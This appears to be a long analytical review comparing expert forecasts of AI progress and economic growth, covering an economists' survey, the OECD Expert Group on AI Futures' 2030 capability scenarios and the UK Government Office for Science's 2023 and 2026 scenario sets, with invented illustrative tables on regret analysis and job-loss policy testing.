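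The dates in the survey are another weakness. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, before that AI would have had much time to affect growth. The second forecast depends on how AI develops between 2030 and 2050, which the scenarios do not specify. One economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three. The method counts disagreement about AI progress in those 20 years as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios combine mental work with robotics, and that respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

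Simpler comparisons support their conclusion, at least up to 2030. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability expected growth of 3.3% if it happened, and the others expected 3.5%. LEAP asked its panel the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in this study, but forecast slightly lower growth under it (3.0%). But for the late 2040s, the economists who thought rapid progress more likely expected more growth from it, 4.0% compared with 3.3%.

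### Why the economists expect modest growth

In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow adoption, as happened with electricity and computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself slow growth by causing unrest.

According to the bottleneck argument in economic theory, the tasks AI cannot do will limit the benefit from those it can. Suppose all production needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and each takes up half of all working hours. If AI does one kind for free and everyone moves to the other, output doubles and then stops rising. If AI instead takes over work that took up 80% of the hours, output rises fivefold.

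Real economies are more flexible than this, but the argument holds as long as more of one task can only partly make up for a lack of another. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution below one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but this limited substitution still holds back growth. Price changes strengthen the effect because when AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on everything else, and the fast-improving industries become a smaller share of GDP.

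Researchers disagree about which tasks will remain bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work will, but it assumes, without proving, that some essential physical tasks will resist automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be checking AI's work, and that even if AI did 99% of the work, the need for humans to do the last 1%, essential oversight, would prevent runaway growth. It also cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.53% to total factor productivity over ten years, because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. That estimate concerns AI that businesses could realistically adopt soon, so it does not apply to the rapid scenario.

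Bottlenecks alone do not explain why the economists' forecasts are so low. They expect annual growth in the late 2040s to be 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Over 20 years, that difference would raise output by about 35%. In the simple example above, AI would only have to take over a quarter of all work to raise output that much, but in the rapid scenario it can outperform people at most tasks. The economists must therefore also expect businesses to leave much of AI's ability unused, or other problems to cancel out much of the gain.

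### The case for much faster growth

People who expect far more growth reply that a bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast. If AI took over 99% of the work in the simple example, output could rise a hundredfold before the remaining 1% stopped it. Over 20 years, that would be growth of 26% a year.

They also question whether any essential human tasks will remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that machines have always needed human workers, so building more machines without adding workers eventually did little to raise output. AI and robots could replace those workers. Factories could then build robots that build more factories, and a shortage of people would no longer slow growth. If manual work were the last obstacle, the reward for automating it would be enormous, and AI systems could help with the research.

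The speed of that research depends on whether AI can accelerate its own progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this depends on *r*, the number of times the effective supply of automated researchers doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.5, the supply grows 2.8-fold, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If *r* is 0.8, the supply grows only 1.7-fold, and progress slows. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

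Those are large assumptions, and bottlenecks could appear in AI research too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement about which ideas to pursue, computing power for experiments and training, and data as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that lasting acceleration requires AI systems to become both cheaper to run and more capable. Otherwise, either the number of automated researchers stops growing or the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

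The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest, because growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model if AI removes every bottleneck. The main question is whether humans will keep doing some essential work, and for how long. Even in the survey's rapid scenario, people still set the overall direction, so the economists' 3.5% is not a forecast for full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose estimate Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, but only if AI can broadly replace human labour.

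The economists' answers fit this account of the disagreement, since those who expected the most growth also expected AI to replace the most workers. About a quarter of the economists, only 15 people, forecast growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress. In that scenario, this group expected labor force participation to fall to 46.6% by 2050, compared with 58% among the rest.

GDP may also be the wrong measure for this dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts an enormous expansion of factories and goods, but notes that GDP could understate it because statisticians struggle to value entirely new products. One economist in the survey similarly noted that many uses of ChatGPT involve no payment, so GDP doesn't count them.

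No economy has ever had machines that outperform most workers, so respondents had no example to learn from. The survey prominently displayed a chart of past American growth beside the question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to the historical average. They could test this by hiding the chart from half of the respondents in a future survey.

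## The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios, ranging from no further progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues chose not to give the scenarios probabilities, unlike the economists, who gave one for each description of AI in 2030. The scenarios grew out of discussions in the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, whose members began in 2023 by deciding which of AI's possible effects governments should pay most attention to.

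### Why the OECD set up the group

The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 were the first intergovernmental standards on AI, and a working party of national delegates helps countries apply them. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the OECD invited 11 outside experts, including some from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, to a closed workshop on risks that future AI might pose. According to the OECD's published notes (2023), the experts agreed that these risks could be critical and perhaps existential, and that they deserved governments' attention.

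The experts also named milestones on the way to AGI, including one for which they gave no date. Large general-purpose models, trained further by rewarding useful actions, would begin to act directly in the world, for example by using the internet to analyse documents and write to people for a user. In March 2025 an Anthropic employee showed the Expert Group a model that analysed legislation and drafted emails.

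The OECD acknowledged that most of the workshop's participants were already concerned with long-term risks, so it wanted wider advice. In the OECD's July 2023 announcement, the new group's co-chairs wrote that most AI policy discussion dealt with present problems, while expert opinion about the future ranged from a golden age to extinction. The OECD asked the group to identify key milestones, medium- to long-term benefits and risks, and policies that could influence them. It also asked members to consider AGI, which it defined as the stage at which AI could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities.

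The three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The group started with 54 members, about a third of them women, from at least 21 countries. The OECD and the co-chairs chose them for variety, including in their opinions about AI, so the group's views can't be taken as a sample of what experts in general think.

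The OECD's list of participants in the first meeting includes seven people from large technology companies and AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Sony) and six officials from national governments or the European Commission. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Seven of the 11 workshop experts are on the list.

The group's role is limited to giving the working party informal advice. The OECD planned a 90-minute meeting every six to eight weeks, but by March 2025 the group had met seven times in 20 months.

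Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD publishes summaries that don't attribute views to individuals. This lets officials and company staff disagree with their employers, but it makes the summaries hard to weigh as evidence. Readers are told that "some" or "several" members held a view, but can't tell whether a doubt about AGI came from a robotics professor or from someone at a company that sells language models. At the first meeting, members agreed that the group should record its disagreements and not force a consensus.

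### From 131 ideas to 30 priorities

OECD staff collected possible benefits, risks and policy responses from research and earlier events, and members added to the list and checked it. The final list had 131 items: 21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 policy solutions. In August 2023 the OECD began asking members to rate each item twice from 0 to 10, so a complete response had 262 ratings.

The first rating was for importance, meaning how much governments should focus on the item. An 8 meant that it was among the most important issues for governments, and a 10 meant that it was the most important of all. The second rating was for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. Members could consider the next 10 to 20 years.

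Staff then plotted the items on a chart with four quadrants. They used the label "policy opportunities" for items that scored high on both scales, and "heightened attention needed" for important items that would be hard to act on. They also calculated the variance of each item's scores to see where members disagreed most.

The group had grown to just over 65 members by June 2024, so the ratings cannot have come from many more people than that. The OECD later surveyed its wider network of AI experts about the levels of risk or capability at which AI should face stricter rules, and 166 people took part.

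The importance scores combine the size of an effect with its probability, so they are not forecasts. One member might give an AI catastrophe an 8 because it seemed very unlikely but immensely harmful, while another might give disinformation the same score because it seemed certain to happen and moderately harmful. The scores therefore show what members wanted governments to watch.

Members found other faults when they saw the early results. The survey was long and barely covered how fast AI would develop, which matters because societies can adapt more easily to slow change. Risks scored somewhat higher than benefits, which some members attributed to people favouring ideas they already knew. Members also worried that readers would mistake a low actionability score for a low priority, when it meant only that a problem was hard to solve.

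The OECD prepared for the group's first scenario exercise in November 2023 by taking the most important 20% of items and keeping those in the upper half of the actionability scale. This would have excluded a grave risk that members thought governments could do little about.

By June 2024 the OECD had listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, six items fewer than in the survey. It was drafting a report on the ten most important of each. This was much more selective for policies than for benefits, since ten is only 15% of 66 but nearly half of 21.

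The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* in November 2024. The table lists the priorities, slightly shortened, in the order used in *AI's potential futures*, an OECD summary for general readers.

| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
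| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| Progress on climate change and other global problems | AI objectives that do not match human intentions | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Cooperation to slow competitive races |
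| Better production and sharing of information | Disasters in critical systems | Research on AI safety |
| Better healthcare and education | Surveillance and loss of privacy | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opaque systems with no clear accountability | Preventing concentration of power |
| More transparent institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at particular benefits |

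The group's list of priorities includes inequality both as something AI might reduce and as something it might worsen. Listing both is reasonable, but it doesn't help a finance ministry judge which to expect. The OECD's estimates of economic gains also range widely, from a 1% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if some form of AGI arrives.

The group's mandate also covered milestones, and in 2023 the OECD planned a report on "prospective milestones". The 2024 report instead set priorities among benefits, risks and policies, and left open what AI would be able to do and when.

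### What members said about AGI

AGI is not among the 30 priorities, though members disagreed at the first meeting about whether it was possible, what it would do, and how much time to spend on it compared with existing systems. It also came up throughout the June 2024 session in which the group planned its second year.

Several members wanted a separate line of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They noted that some experts and company leaders expected AGI by 2027 or sooner, and asked how governments could prepare if this proved correct. They were particularly interested in how people could keep control of such systems.

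Others thought AGI already got too much attention, from both optimists and pessimists. One member said that large technology companies often encouraged the discussion to help raise money, and that narrower systems could cause great difficulties without reaching AGI. Another wanted the group to start with the risks that had the best evidence. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent idea.

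One member proposed imagining "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and others hardly change, rather than a world transformed by superintelligence. For example, language models might become far more capable but still invent facts. Forecasters can then ask what each ability would change without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. The 2026 scenarios took a similar approach.

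At the same meeting, the OECD also said that its foresight unit was working with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to have experts and superforecasters estimate the probability of some of the benefits and risks the group had identified. The OECD called this an experiment because it had not used the method before.

### How the scenarios took shape

In November 2024, members decided that the group was best at developing scenarios. The OECD (2025) presented the first plan in March 2025, with four levels of AI capability for 2035: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative one. It intended to gather evidence for and against each level, assess their relative likelihood and work out what each would mean for policy.

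Some members objected that this distinguished futures only by how capable AI was, when a government's problems would also depend on how reliable AI was, who controlled it and how widely people used it. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be impossible to compare. The group compromised by describing technical capabilities first and leaving their use in society for later. Members also thought 2035 was too distant to be the only date, given how fast AI was changing, and the published scenarios describe 2030.

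Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, past trends and interviews with nine specialists in computer science or robotics. Eight worked at universities in Chile, Sweden, Britain, Japan, the United States, Ireland and Canada, and the ninth worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. They included Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the Expert Group, and Yoshua Bengio, who had attended its first meeting. None worked for an AI company, but the Expert Group later reviewed the scenarios, and some of its members came from companies.

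The interviewers asked the experts eight open questions but did not ask for any probabilities. They asked about the best performance the experts expected AI to achieve reliably by 2030, how much human help it would need, and what it would still be unable to do. They also asked for the evidence behind these views and whether different abilities would improve together. Finally, they asked when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities.

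To make the scenarios comparable, Hobbs and colleagues described each one using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. "Metacognition" is the ability to check one's own reasoning and know how far to trust it. "Robotic intelligence" is the ability to act independently in a natural environment, and "physical manipulation" is the ability to handle objects. The last row shows the longest software task that AI would complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

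| | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
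| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task length, mid-2030 | | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues chose the 2030 scores themselves as illustrations and did not calculate them from the interviews. Their baseline for 2025 was also slightly out of date, because it used scores from late 2024, before AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore have happened before they published it.

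The scenarios are also unevenly spaced. From late 2024 to "slows", the nine scores rise by a total of 4 points, then by another 7 to "continues" and another 10 to "accelerates". Points on different scales are not strictly comparable, but the step to "accelerates" is clearly the largest. That scenario comes close to LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a variant in which AI scores 5 on all nine scales, so that robots match people as well.

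### How "progress continues" works

In this scenario, AI improves as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. The largest gains, from 2 to 4, are in problem solving and metacognition. Together they allow an AI system to carry out a long project on its own once people have set the goal and the limits, because it can notice and correct its own mistakes.

The rating for knowledge, learning and memory rises only to 4, because AI still does not learn continuously as a person does. It relies instead on large working memories, stored notes and frequent retraining. Robots are rated 3 and can do some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses.

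The task lengths come from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every seven months. In the "stalls" scenario, the length doubles once more, to four hours, and then stops rising, so it must start at two hours. At the seven-month rate, it would double about 8.1 times in the 57 months from October 2025 to mid-2030, reaching roughly 560 hours.

The 560 hours match the table's 24 days only if a day has 24 hours. The two days for "slows", in which each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, are also consistent with 24-hour days. Someone working eight hours a day would need about 70 days. Hobbs and colleagues describe the scenario as one in which AI can do projects that take a person about a month, but their extrapolation implies more than three months of working time.

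Each scenario also has two variants in which abilities improve unevenly, much like the "mediocre futures" that a member had proposed. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "continues", learning and memory stay at 3. Problem solving reaches only 3 and social interaction stays at 2, because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. In "Digital-only AI", the thinking scores are the same as in the main scenario, but robots don't improve.

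The main argument for this scenario is that developers appeared able to keep making progress. Since 2010 the computing power used to train leading models had more than quadrupled every year, and by one estimate this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity would become a limit. Researchers had also found more efficient methods, which halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

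Progress could slow if larger models bring smaller gains. Training a model to reason works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and the skill might not carry over to messier work. Cost could also become a problem. The cost of the computing power for training a leading model had risen 2.8-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would make it about 170 times higher.

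The case for the "accelerates" scenario depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research, and the experiments available by October 2025 had conflicting results. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, AI made experienced developers about 20% slower, although they believed it had sped them up.

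### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The experts mostly expected AI performance in 2030 to fall between "slows" and "continues". They expected the fastest progress in mathematics, programming and tasks done on a computer, and slower progress in robotics, creativity and long-range planning. But they all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI might surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even over several decades. A few expected slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI later. Hobbs and colleagues do not say how many held each view.

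They say they did not assign probabilities because nobody knew whether the causes of recent progress would keep working, and because the experts disagreed and had little confidence in their own predictions.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason not to give probabilities, because a probability expresses uncertainty. Someone with no idea which of four scenarios will happen can give each 25%. The economists were also very unsure but still gave probabilities.

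The way the scenarios were built provides better reasons. Hobbs and colleagues say that the four do not cover every possibility. For example, AI might improve quickly until 2027 and then stop. Probabilities for the four would therefore not have to add up to 100%. The boundaries between the scenarios are also unclear. If AI reached 4 for problem solving but stayed at 3 for creativity, forecasters would not know which scenario had come true. Finally, nine people chosen for their knowledge are too few to represent expert opinion.

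But the paper does contain verbal judgements of likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues consider it likely that new methods will bring some advances by 2030 and that larger models will bring at least small gains, which counts against "stalls". They also report that expectations fell between "slows" and "continues", which suggests that these two are the most probable. They don't say how much more probable, and "plausible" could mean 2% or 40%.

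In November 2024, when members asked how the group should handle disagreements, one of them suggested publishing the distribution of answers. The OECD could have taken this middle course by defining the boundaries more sharply, asking all 65 or so members for probabilities, and publishing the full spread. Governments would then have known whether "accelerates" was the view of two members or of twenty.

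### Whether such a wide range can guide a decision

As a forecast for 2030, a range from a plateau in AI progress to superhuman AI rules out very little.

The case for using scenarios is that a government can test its plans against them, as the British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also argues, and choose a plan that works acceptably in all of them. For example, a labour ministry might be deciding how to prepare for workers losing their jobs to AI. The invented figures below are total costs in billions of dollars, including the harm that the ministry fails to prevent.

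| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| Prepare in stages | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Full programme now | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option in the same scenario. If progress accelerates, waiting costs $30 billion and the full programme would have cost $9 billion, so the regret of waiting is $21 billion. Preparing in stages never has a regret of more than $5 billion. A ministry that wants to avoid large mistakes can therefore choose to prepare in stages without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

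This rule gives the most extreme scenario great influence, however unlikely it is. The ministry might reject waiting even if it were the cheapest option in every scenario except a very improbable one. To check for this, the ministry needs probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, the full programme becomes cheaper on average than preparing in stages only when "accelerates" has at least a 48% chance. An official who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 40% could therefore agree on the same plan.

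Preparing in stages also beats waiting on average if "continues" and "accelerates" have a combined chance of more than 29%. The experts' expectations make a chance that high easy to believe, even without exact figures.

The method works less well for decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse. A government can expand a training scheme later, but it has to commit to a whole nuclear power station before it can see how AI develops. For such decisions, the difference between a 5% and a 40% chance of "accelerates" may change the right choice, and the OECD scenarios do not help estimate that chance. The paper also does not apply the test, because it omits the analysis of each scenario's policy implications that was originally planned.

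A government that prepares in stages would also not know quickly which scenario it is in. Under the paper's assumptions about how fast task length doubles, by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about seven hours under "slows", eight under "continues" and nine under "accelerates". Those figures are too close to tell apart, though AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 already make "stalls" hard to defend. By the end of 2028 the lengths would be about 25, 86 and 350 hours. A government could decide now which of these would trigger the next stage of its programme, but it might have to wait until 2028 for a clear signal, with less than two years left before the scenarios end.

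## The British government's scenarios for 2030

Some members of the OECD's Expert Group objected to scenarios that differed only in how capable AI became. The British government's scenarios also vary who controls AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. The Government Office for Science, the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, has produced two sets. The first, in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), was produced quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The second, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026.

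### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built the scenarios from critical uncertainties, factors that are very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. It set aside trends it considered fairly certain, such as further improvement in the leading models over the next few years. Through research and workshops, it identified 27 uncertainties, then grouped them into five broader ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

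More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in the workshops or reviewed drafts. The office thanks 29 outside experts by name, six of whom worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

For each of the five uncertainties, the office described two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as tightly controlled or open access to AI. This gave 32 possible combinations. To reduce the number, the team used morphological analysis, which compares every pair of outcomes and discards any combination containing a pair that does not make sense together.

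If experts thought, for example, that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI, they would reject the eight of the 32 combinations that include both outcomes. If they also ruled out very capable AI alongside close global cooperation, they would reject six more, because two of the eight combinations with that pair would already be gone. That would leave 18. The real analysis left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

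| 2023 scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The scenarios were chosen by a vote for variety, so they are not necessarily the most likely futures. "AI Disappoints", for example, combines weak AI with tightly controlled access and fairly good safety. But the experts had said weak AI fitted best with open access, because slow progress would let open-source developers catch up, and with poor safety, because many different weak systems would be hard to regulate.

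### Why the first set had no favourable future

The 2023 scenarios contain no new British government policies, so that officials can add their own and see what difference they make. Most of the experts thought a good future would require government action. The Government Office for Science therefore left out any scenario that was mostly favourable, and described AI's possible benefits separately.

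The scenarios focus on problems, which makes sense for finding weaknesses in a plan, but anyone who reads them as a forecast will come away too gloomy. When the office showed them to 32 members of the public, the participants liked "AI Disappoints" best. The office accepts that its focus on problems probably made the benefits harder to grasp, though participants were already more worried than excited before seeing any scenario.

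The office also warned that it might have missed evidence or points of view because the experts had worked so fast, and that parts of the scenarios could soon be out of date. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Each scenario lists "key turning points in 2025", and nearly a third of that year had passed by the time the report came out.

### What changed in 2026

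The Government Office for Science made the second set of scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Officials from 13 departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops. The office names 16 outside experts who helped, four of whom had also helped in 2023. Only one of the 16, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, worked at a leading AI developer.

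Two others, Hamish Hobbs and Francesca Rossi, also had leading roles in the OECD's work, so any agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The office kept all five uncertainties and added a sixth, labour displacement, which had been part of "use". It separated the two because wide use of AI does not always lead to heavy job losses. It also moved shortages of chips and data from "access" to "capability", and renamed "safety" as "security".

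Four of the 2026 scenarios are rewritten from earlier ones. The office added the fifth, "Augmented Growth", to better balance risks and opportunities. The new scenario replaces "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose main themes are now part of "Take-Off".

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
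| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The access score for "Slow Burn" is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in the office's comparison with the 2023 set.

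The separate score for jobs is useful because job losses in the scenarios don't depend only on how capable the AI is. "Open Frontier" has weaker AI than "Augmented Growth" but more job losses, because its businesses use AI to replace staff. In "Augmented Growth", most firms use AI to produce more, and people still check most of its work. "Transformation Economy" assumes the same AI as "Augmented Growth" but has far heavier job losses.

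However, "Augmented Growth" does not fully follow the rule against including British policy. Its good outcome depends partly on safety standards agreed by the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. An official who wanted to use the scenario to test a plan for such standards would find that it already includes them.

### What AI can do in each scenario

The five scenarios assume three levels of capability in 2030.

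| Progress by 2030 | Scenarios | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Writes nearly all code and completes some digital tasks that would take a skilled person days, but needs people for open-ended work and original ideas |
| Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Matches an average person at most mental tasks and completes projects that could take an experienced person a month or longer |
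| Takes off | Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, keeps learning in use and rapidly improves AI itself |

Even the slowest of the 2026 scenarios assume much that was speculative in 2023. That year, the Government Office for Science asked whether truly autonomous AI agents would exist by 2030, and noted a debate over whether models could reason at all. In its 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints", AI still struggled with tasks with several steps. In every 2026 scenario, teams of agents plan work, delegate it and check one another's results.

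The scores in the two sets are therefore not comparable. The office lowered the capability score from 3 in "AI 'Wild West'" to 1 in "Open Frontier", but the AI in the newer scenario is more capable. In the 2023 scenario, AI mainly produces convincing text, video and cloned voices, while in the 2026 scenario it can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has also moved down the capability scale. Both reports define it as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. The 2023 report put an early form of AGI at the top of its scale. In the 2026 report, AI at the middle of the scale roughly meets the definition, so three of the five scenarios now include AGI. The 2023 report treated superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, as a "wildcard" that was possible but unlikely by 2030. The 2026 scenario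 "Take-Off" comes close to superintelligence.

For software, even the middle level may be too cautious. The Government Office for Science cites tests by the evaluator METR in which the length of task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere the office uses the same seven-month doubling time as the OECD. A working month of 160 hours is another 3.7 doublings away. AI would reach it in the spring of 2028 at the seven-month rate, or in early 2027 at the three-month rate. In "Transformation Economy", AI of this kind arrives in 2029.

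The office cautions that these tests are weak evidence of how AI performs on less structured work. The middle scenarios also require AI to make few errors across most office tasks. That is much harder than succeeding at half of a set of software tasks, so a later date for these scenarios is reasonable. The lowest level looks more dated because it assumes that AI in 2030 still cannot achieve breakthroughs by itself. Like the OECD's "stalls" scenario, it is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026.

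### Testing a plan for job losses

The office wants departments to use the scenarios in three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In a stress test, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) also lists six general instructions, including deciding what to measure to tell which future is arriving.

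The 2023 report provides a grid for stress tests, with four questions to answer for each scenario:

- What would make the policy easier or harder to carry out?
- Would it count as a success in 2030?
- Who would gain, and who would lose?
- What should the department start, stop or change now?

Suppose a department plans to offer anyone who loses an office job to AI a year of paid retraining for a different office job. The plan and the assessments of it below are invented, but the job losses come from the 2026 scenarios.

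| Scenario | What happens to jobs | Does the plan work? | What to change now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mainly affect junior staff, and some firms simply hire fewer people | Partly, but it misses people who were never hired | Include people looking for a first job |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers, who generally find work but often at much lower pay | Partly, because few well-paid new roles exist | Add temporary wage support |
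| Augmented Growth | Unemployment stays stable and many new roles appear in running and overseeing AI | Yes | Teach the skills those roles need |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those replaced find work | No, because AI can do most office jobs and falling tax revenue makes the plan hard to fund | Prepare training for care and construction |
| Take-Off | Unemployment is even higher, but the economy grows fast and owners of assets take most of the gains | No, for lack of office jobs, though the country is richer | Prepare income support and ways to pay for it |

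The original plan works well in only one of the five scenarios. Two of the changes, supporting young people who cannot get a first job and supporting workers who have to take a pay cut, would help in every scenario except "Augmented Growth". The department could make both changes now, whichever scenario it expects.

Training for care or construction work is harder to time. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" assume the same AI, so the department could not tell from AI's better test scores which of them was coming. It would have to watch whether people who lost office jobs were finding new ones, and whether firms still had staff checking AI's work. In "Transformation Economy" the job losses come suddenly from 2029, so the department would have to prepare the courses before it was sure they were needed.

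The grid cannot show how many people retraining would help. The scenarios leave out British policy, so the half who find work in "Transformation Economy" do so without the retraining plan. Some of the others are unemployed because people have less money and are spending less, which retraining would not solve.

Anyone running the same test in 2023 would have focused on different workers. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", robots and driverless vehicles have already displaced people in farming, taxis and freight. In "Transformation Economy", office workers lose their jobs first, and physical work is comparatively secure until after 2030.

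Several assumptions could also make the test misleading. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that businesses will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but acknowledges that laws, habits or high costs could prevent this and so reduce job losses. Shortages of electricity and computing power could limit the use of AI in many futures. The scenarios also cover the number of jobs in more detail than their quality.

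Like the OECD, the office published no estimates of how likely its scenarios are, so each department has to decide which ones to take seriously. The health department, whose work the office presents as a case study, assumed that AI would be highly capable. It tested its policies only against "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended each scenario further into the future.

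That choice lets the department concentrate on the largest changes, but it keeps the department from seeing which plans would fail if progress slowed. For example, a decision to train fewer radiologists might look safe in all three scenarios but still leave hospitals short of staff in "Slow Burn", where public opposition keeps AI out of some healthcare.

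## Foreign policy and national security professionals

Two of the uncertainties behind the British government's scenarios are who controls AI and how well countries cooperate. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asked foreign policy experts to forecast closely related outcomes for 2035. At about the same time another American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), asked people with national security experience when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether people would keep control of AI, and how much risk was acceptable.

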